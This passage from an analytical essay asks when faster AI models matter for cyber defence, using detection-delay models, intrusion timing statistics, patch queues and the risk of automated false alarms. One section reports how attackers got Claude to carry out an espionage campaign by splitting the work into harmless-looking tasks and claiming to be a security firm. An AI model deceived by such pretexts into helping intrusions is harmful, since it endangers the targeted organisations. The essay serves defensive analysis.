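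Detection time also includes the wait before the model receives any input. A scanner that takes a minute but runs once a week will notice a new problem after three and a half days on average. Running it every hour cuts the average wait to 30 minutes. If a small model's low price makes such frequent scans affordable, it can save much more time than the model's low latency does.

### Lohn's delay model

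Lohn's calculations for layered defences assumed a strategy that *Defense in Depth* (Lohn, 2019) calls blockade, in which at least one layer has to hold. In the other strategy, delay, every layer eventually fails, and the defender hopes to find and remove the attacker before the last one does. With a password, for example, a blockade depends on how likely the attacker is to guess it, and a delay depends on how long the guessing takes.

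Suppose the attacker needs an average time τ to get past each of n defences, and the defender has a constant chance λ of noticing the attacker per unit of time. The attack then lasts τn, and the chance that it goes unnoticed throughout is:

e^(−λτn)

If the defender takes six minutes on average to notice an intruder, and each of ten defences takes six minutes to break, then λτ is 1 and the attacker's chance of breaking all ten unnoticed is e^(−10), or about one in 22,000. If the attacker becomes ten times faster and the defender doesn't, that chance rises to 37%.

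If both sides become ten times faster, λ rises tenfold, τ falls to a tenth, and the chance that a single attack goes unnoticed stays the same. But as Lohn points out, faster attackers can also make more attacks in the same period. The chance that at least one goes unnoticed is about 4% with 1,000 attacks a year and 37% with 10,000. Three more defences would lower the 37% to about 2%.

Lohn's formula treats noticing an attacker as the same as removing one. But removal takes some further time R, so the defender has to notice the attack at least that long before it ends. Adding R to the formula makes the attacker's chance of success e^(−λ(τn − R)), or 1 if R is longer than the whole attack. In the example of an hour-long attack, a removal time of 30 minutes raises that chance from one in 22,000 to one in 150.

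Equal speed-ups in attack and detection no longer cancel if R, the time needed to remove the intruder, stays the same. An attack that is ten times faster lasts six minutes, so a team that needs 30 minutes for removal will always be too late, however quickly its models raise the alarm. The odds return to one in 150 only if removal also becomes ten times faster.

A model's own latency adds to R. In the original example, an extra ten seconds raises the attacker's chance only from 0.67% to 0.69%, whereas doubling the detection rate λ lowers it to 0.005%. A specialist therefore helps much more here by recognising more of the attacker's actions than by answering sooner.

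### Minutes to spread, days to discover

The best-known measure of an intruder's speed is breakout time, the period between getting into a first computer and moving to another. The security company CrowdStrike's *2026 Global Threat Report* (2026) puts the average for criminal intrusions at 29 minutes in 2025. The company calls that 65% faster than in 2024, which implies an average of about 48 minutes that year. The fastest intruder took 27 seconds. CrowdStrike also reports that the attacker in one intrusion began stealing data within four minutes.

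A team that needs half an hour to contain an intruder will often be too late, but software that isolates the first computer 11 seconds after a recognisable sign of attack could stop even the 27-second intruder, if the sign appears early enough. Most of the benefit comes from automating the response. The slow model is fast enough for this, and a defender could use the spare seconds to run a larger, more accurate model.

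Mandiant, Google's incident-response business, reports an even shorter interval. Some criminals specialise in breaking in and then hand their access to another group, such as one that deploys ransomware. According to Mandiant's *M-Trends 2026 Report* (2026), the median time from break-in to hand-off fell from more than eight hours in 2022 to 22 seconds in 2025. The main reason is that the first group now installs the second group's tools during the break-in instead of selling the access later.

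After the 22-second handoff, the second group may wait before doing anything, so defenders may have longer to prevent harm. Such handoffs appeared in only 9% of Mandiant's 2025 investigations, according to Help Net Security's *Attackers are handing off access in 22 seconds, Mandiant finds*. But they do make minor alarms more urgent. When a fake browser update infected one laptop, the security team used to have most of a working day before a more dangerous group arrived. Mandiant now advises treating such infections as a warning of a larger attack.

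Mandiant also found that intruders went undiscovered for a median of 14 days, up from 11 the year before. Ten seconds is less than a thousandth of a percent of 14 days. In these cases, the defender had either missed the signs or never looked in the right place, so a faster verdict on the same evidence would not have helped. Outsiders discovered the intrusion first in 34% of cases, and in another 14% the attackers announced it themselves.

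### The pace of an AI-run intrusion

Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) describes how a group that the company believes was sponsored by the Chinese state used Claude to attack about 30 organisations. A handful of the intrusions succeeded. The AI did 80% to 90% of the work, and at its busiest it made thousands of requests, often several per second. Anthropic first wrote "thousands of requests per second" and later corrected it.

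Single requests took less than a second, but whole stages of the attack took hours. In one example from Anthropic, Claude spent one to four hours finding a weakness, writing an exploit and exploring the network behind it, while a human operator spent two to ten minutes reviewing the results and approving the attack. In another, Claude took two to six hours to copy and sort a database, and the operator needed five to 20 minutes. Claude also reported passwords that didn't work and secrets that were already public, so the attackers had to check its results, which slowed them down.

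*The Impact of AI on the Cyber Offense-Defense Balance* (Lohn, 2025) notes that single actions in cyber conflict happen at network speed, while whole campaigns move more slowly. The time an attack takes is also one of nine arguments the paper collects for a defensive advantage. Attacks still take time even with stronger models, and the fastest successful run on the UK's hardest test network took more than five hours.

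Checking each request to Claude faster would probably not have stopped the campaign sooner. The attackers had divided their work into small tasks that looked legitimate in isolation, and told Claude that it was helping a security company test its clients' defences. The sustained pattern of their activity eventually exposed them. A small model could help recognise such a pattern, but only by considering many requests together, and a ten-second delay in doing so would hardly matter. Anthropic then took ten days to work out the full extent of the operation, banning accounts and warning victims as it went.

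### Floods, encryption and phone calls

In a traffic flood, attackers send so much data that a website can't serve its real visitors. In May 2025 the internet company Cloudflare blocked one that delivered 37.4 terabytes in 45 seconds, which left almost no time for a person to respond. Filtering such a flood means discarding packets as they arrive, so a network device has very little time to decide which ones to drop. But many floods do little lasting harm once they stop, so the main benefit of a fast filter is preventing the outage itself.

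Ransomware leaves slightly more time. In 2022 the software company Splunk timed how long ten ransomware families took to encrypt almost 100,000 files. The median sample needed about 43 minutes, but LockBit, the fastest family, typically finished in less than six, encrypting about 280 files a second. At that rate, the victim loses about 3,000 files if software stops LockBit after 11 seconds, and about 280 if it does so after 1.01 seconds. A team that needs half an hour to respond would save nothing, so here the fast model and the automatic response are valuable only together. AI is unlikely to shorten these times much because, as Lohn notes, a disk encrypts at the same speed whoever gives the command.

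A warning about a scam call has to arrive before the victim sends money or reads out a code. Such calls are a growing problem for companies too. Mandiant traced 11% of the intrusions it investigated in 2025 to voice phishing, often by a caller who persuades an IT help desk to reset a password, and 6% to phishing emails. A warning within a few seconds can still stop the reset, but analyzing the recording the next morning is too late. A model therefore has to keep up with the conversation, but answering in 10 milliseconds instead of one second makes no practical difference.

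### Moving the deadline

Defenders can sometimes give themselves more time instead of using a faster model. A mail server can hold a suspicious attachment for ten minutes, a bank can delay an unusual transfer until the next day, and a company can require a second person to approve a new administrator account. Lohn counts such delays among the defence's few advantages in speed, and also mentions limiting the rate of file transfers and locking accounts. Stealing a terabyte over a one-gigabit connection takes a little over two hours, but almost two days if the company limits large outgoing transfers to 50 megabits a second.

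Holding items until they are checked delays harmless ones too. A fast model can reduce this delay by choosing which items to hold for a larger model or a person to judge. If it holds one email in 1,000 for ten minutes, the average delay per email is 0.6 seconds. Defenders need fast verdicts most for packets and live conversation, which aren't practical to hold.

Holding messages also avoids a race between the detector and the recipient, which the phishing model in *Will AI Make Cyber Swords or Shields* (Lohn and Jackson, 2022) leaves out. In that model, the attacker sends several messages to one company and succeeds if at least one person falls for them and no person or detector reports any of them. Each extra message raises the chance of both a click and a report, so there is a best number to send. For ordinary phishing that number is 26, which gives a 28% chance of success. If AI writes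 every message as persuasively as a skilled human who has researched the victim, nine messages succeed 84% of the time. A detector that recognises a quarter of these messages brings the chance of success back to 28%.

This calculation assumes that one report lets the defenders find and neutralise all the other messages. But if an employee clicks one minute after delivery, a report that arrives five minutes later is too late. A server that scores each message before delivering it avoids this problem, and it can take several seconds per message.

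The deadline for responding also depends on whether the harm can be undone. A company with good backups can restore encrypted files, so it can tolerate a slower response. But Mandiant found ransomware groups systematically deleting backups and attacking the systems that companies need for recovery. If the attacker can reach every backup, the company has to respond before they are deleted, which may happen before any file is encrypted. A backup that nobody on the company's network can alter or delete restores the extra time. It doesn't help with stolen data, because the company can't recall the attacker's copy.

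### Attackers who take their time

Some attackers move slowly on purpose because rapid activity sets off alarms. Espionage intrusions in Mandiant's investigations went undetected for a median of 122 days. Those involving BRICKSTORM, a tool that gives intruders hidden access to a network, went undetected for 393 days on average. The attackers often install it on equipment such as routers and virtual-machine servers that can't run the usual detection software.

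Against these intruders, long records and broad coverage matter more than latency. Many companies keep their activity logs for only 90 days, so by the time they discover a 393-day intrusion, they have deleted the records of how it began. A specialist model that scores each login separately may also miss someone who logs in once a week with a valid password. Finding that person may require comparing months of activity, and an overnight analysis is fast enough for that. A cheap model could still help by making it affordable to check the neglected equipment and the old logs.

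An attacker can study a copy of the defender's software without creating any events on the defender's network, so even a perfect event screener with no delay would see only the finished attack. Before the attack, the defender can compete only by searching the same code for flaws, where speed means covering more code in a week rather than returning a verdict in milliseconds.

How much this kind of speed helps depends on the searcher. Lohn and Jackson describe the number of new flaws found per week as:

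R = C × t^(−α)

Here t is the number of weeks spent searching, C sets the initial rate, and α measures how quickly the searcher runs out of new finds. Tests of simple fuzzing, in which a program feeds altered inputs to the software until it crashes, gave values of α between 2 and 4. For the many participants in bug bounty programmes, α was about 0.4.

With Lohn and Jackson's estimate of C for fuzzing and an α of 3, the fuzzer finds about 42 flaws between the end of the first week and the end of the tenth. Ninety more weeks would add less than one. The bounty hunters' total rises from about 30 after ten weeks to about 150 after a hundred. Making the fuzzer ten times faster would therefore help very little after a few weeks, whereas ten times as much work by the bounty hunters would find five times as many flaws.

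A small specialist that recognises only familiar patterns probably behaves more like the fuzzer. It can still be useful before a product's release, when the aim is to remove as many flaws as possible quickly. Lohn and Jackson argue that faster methods are better than more creative ones for this, because the creative ones keep finding flaws that somebody then has to manage.

### Weeks to install a patch

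Finding a flaw protects nobody until the software's owner fixes it and users install the fix. Verizon's *2026 Data Breach Investigations Report* tracks how organisations fix flaws that attackers are already known to be exploiting. The median time to fix one completely was 43 days, up from 32 the year before, and organisations completely fixed only 26% of them, down from 38%. The typical organisation also had 50% more of these flaws to deal with. If finding a flaw takes ten hours and fixing it everywhere takes 43 days, a scanner that is ten times faster saves less than 1% of the total time.

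Installing a patch is usually slower than writing one. Lohn and Jackson estimate from older data that developers had a patch ready before the public announcement of 78% of flaws, but that it typically took about 100 days for half of the affected systems to install one. They conclude that automating exploit writing would help attackers more than automating patch writing would help defenders, and that faster installation could matter more than either.

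Attackers often don't wait that long. The security company VulnCheck tracks flaws with evidence of real attacks. *State of Exploitation 1H-2026* (Garrity, 2026) analyses the 495 flaws that VulnCheck added in the first half of 2026. The table uses the breakdown in the longer VulnCheck version of the report.

| First evidence of an attack | Share of exploited flaws |
|---|---|
| On or before the day of publication | 23% |
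| Within the next month | 15% |
| Later in the first year | 32% |
| After more than a year | 30% |

An organisation that takes 43 days to install a fix is too late for at least 38% of these flaws if attackers choose it as an early target. Installing fixes within three days, as a US government directive recommends for the most dangerous flaws, would help with many of the attacks that begin later, but it can't help with the 23%. For those, defenders need either to find the flaw before attackers do or to recognise the attack without knowing about the flaw. Event screening can help with the latter.

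VulnCheck found that the median time from a flaw's publication to the first known attack was 80 days, down from 120 in 2025. *M-Trends 2026* (Kutscher, 2026) gives Mandiant's estimate of the mean time to exploit as minus seven days, meaning that attacks began, on average, a week before a patch was available. The two figures are compatible because VulnCheck's is a median measured from publication and includes flaws that were years old before anyone attacked them, while Mandiant's is a mean measured from the release of the patch.

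It isn't clear that AI has sped up exploitation in general. In the first half of 2026, about 200 flaws had their first known attack within a month of publication, much the same as in earlier periods, although the number of published flaws had risen by 45% in six months. But individual attacks can be very fast. *Dynamic Attack Surfaces* (Cosandal, Etcibasi et al., 2026) cites a 2026 campaign in which an attacker used hundreds of AI agents against newly announced flaws in PaperCut, a print-management program. The agents took less than four hours to produce the first working break-in, and the attacker went on to compromise at least 440 systems in 48 countries.

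Cosandal and colleagues model flaws as customers in a queue. New flaws appear at a rate γ, the defender finds each one after an average time of 1 ÷ δ, and the repair team can fix them at a rate μ. The average life of a flaw is then:

1 ÷ δ + 1 ÷ (μ − γ)

Suppose 10 new flaws appear each week, the team can fix 12 a week, and finding each one takes a week on average. A flaw then lasts 10.5 days, with 7 to be found and 3.5 to be fixed. Finding flaws in a day cuts the total to 4.5 days, but finding them in a minute cuts it only to 3.5. At that point, raising the team's capacity from 12 to 14 fixes a week would halve the remaining time.

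Better searching can lengthen the queue if it uncovers a backlog of old flaws. If 11.9 flaws a week reached the same team, the average wait for a fix would rise from half a week to ten weeks. Above 12 a week, the queue would grow without limit. *When Discovery Outpaces Remediation* (2026) warns of this and argues that organisations should pair faster discovery with automated fixing and give priority to the flaws that attackers are most likely to use.

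Cosandal and colleagues also consider attackers who attract more attackers, so that interest in an unfixed flaw grows exponentially. The expected number of successful attacks per flaw stays finite only if this growth rate is below both δ and μ − γ. Otherwise, a few flaws go unfixed for so long, and attract so many attacks, that the average is infinite. Real attackers eventually lose interest, so the average would not be infinite in practice, but the condition shows that defenders have to both find and fix flaws fast enough to keep pace with the growth in attackers. In one of the paper's examples, AI amplifies attack and defence by the same factor, and the defender still loses control because attacker interest grows too fast for the rate at which flaws are discovered, even though fixing has become fast enough.

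### When software acts on a wrong verdict

When a defense must act within milliseconds, nobody has time to review its verdict, so a false alarm takes effect immediately. On April 21, 2010, an update to McAfee's antivirus software made it mistake svchost.exe, an essential part of Windows XP, for a virus and quarantine the file. Affected computers lost their network connections or restarted repeatedly, and technicians had to repair many of them by hand because the corrected update couldn't reach offline computers.

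An hour's delay for review would probably have prevented most of the damage. The same is true of the CrowdStrike outage of July 2024, although its cause was a faulty update rather than a wrong verdict. The company withdrew the update after 78 minutes, but by Microsoft's estimate it had already crashed 8.5 million computers. Security software has to distribute new information quickly to keep up with attackers, so it also distributes mistakes quickly.

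An automatic response is worth having, on average, if:

share of alarms that are real × harm prevented > share that are false × cost of a mistake

On the billion-event network, a detector with a false positive rate of one in a million raises about ten false alarms for every real one. If each false alarm cuts off an employee's laptop at a cost of $100, the response pays for itself when stopping an attack saves more than about $1,000. If each one shuts down a payment system at a cost of $100,000, stopping an attack has to save more than about $1 million.

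The average doesn't show the worst case, in which every copy makes the same mistake at once. Operators can limit the damage by trying each new version on a few machines first, capping how many computers the software may isolate per hour, and exempting essential systems. But a cap that prevents a company-wide outage may also stop the software from containing a company-wide attack, and attackers will look for the exempt systems.

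Temporary actions are safer than permanent ones. For example, a fast model could pause a program that has rewritten 300 files in a second, and a slower model or a person could then decide whether it is ransomware or a backup. If it is a backup, the pause delays it by a minute.

### A test for any defensive task

These questions show whether a faster model would help with a particular task.

1. Does the attack produce anything the defender can check before the harm is done? If the attacker is still studying a private copy of the software, event screening can't help, and the defender should search for flaws instead.
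2. When does the harm become permanent? The deadline for a transfer is the last moment the bank can recall it, not the moment the customer presses "send".
3. How long do deciding and acting take? If they use up all the time before the deadline, the defender has to shorten them first.
4. Would a slower, more accurate model also finish in time? If so, and if the defender can afford it, speed is no reason to choose the small one.
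5. Can the defender hold the item, limit its rate or make the harm reversible? If harmless users can tolerate the delay, this may be cheaper and safer than an instant verdict.
6. If only an instant, automatic response will do, what would happen if it were wrong on every machine at once? If the answer is worse than the attack, the software should take a milder action or leave the decision to a person.
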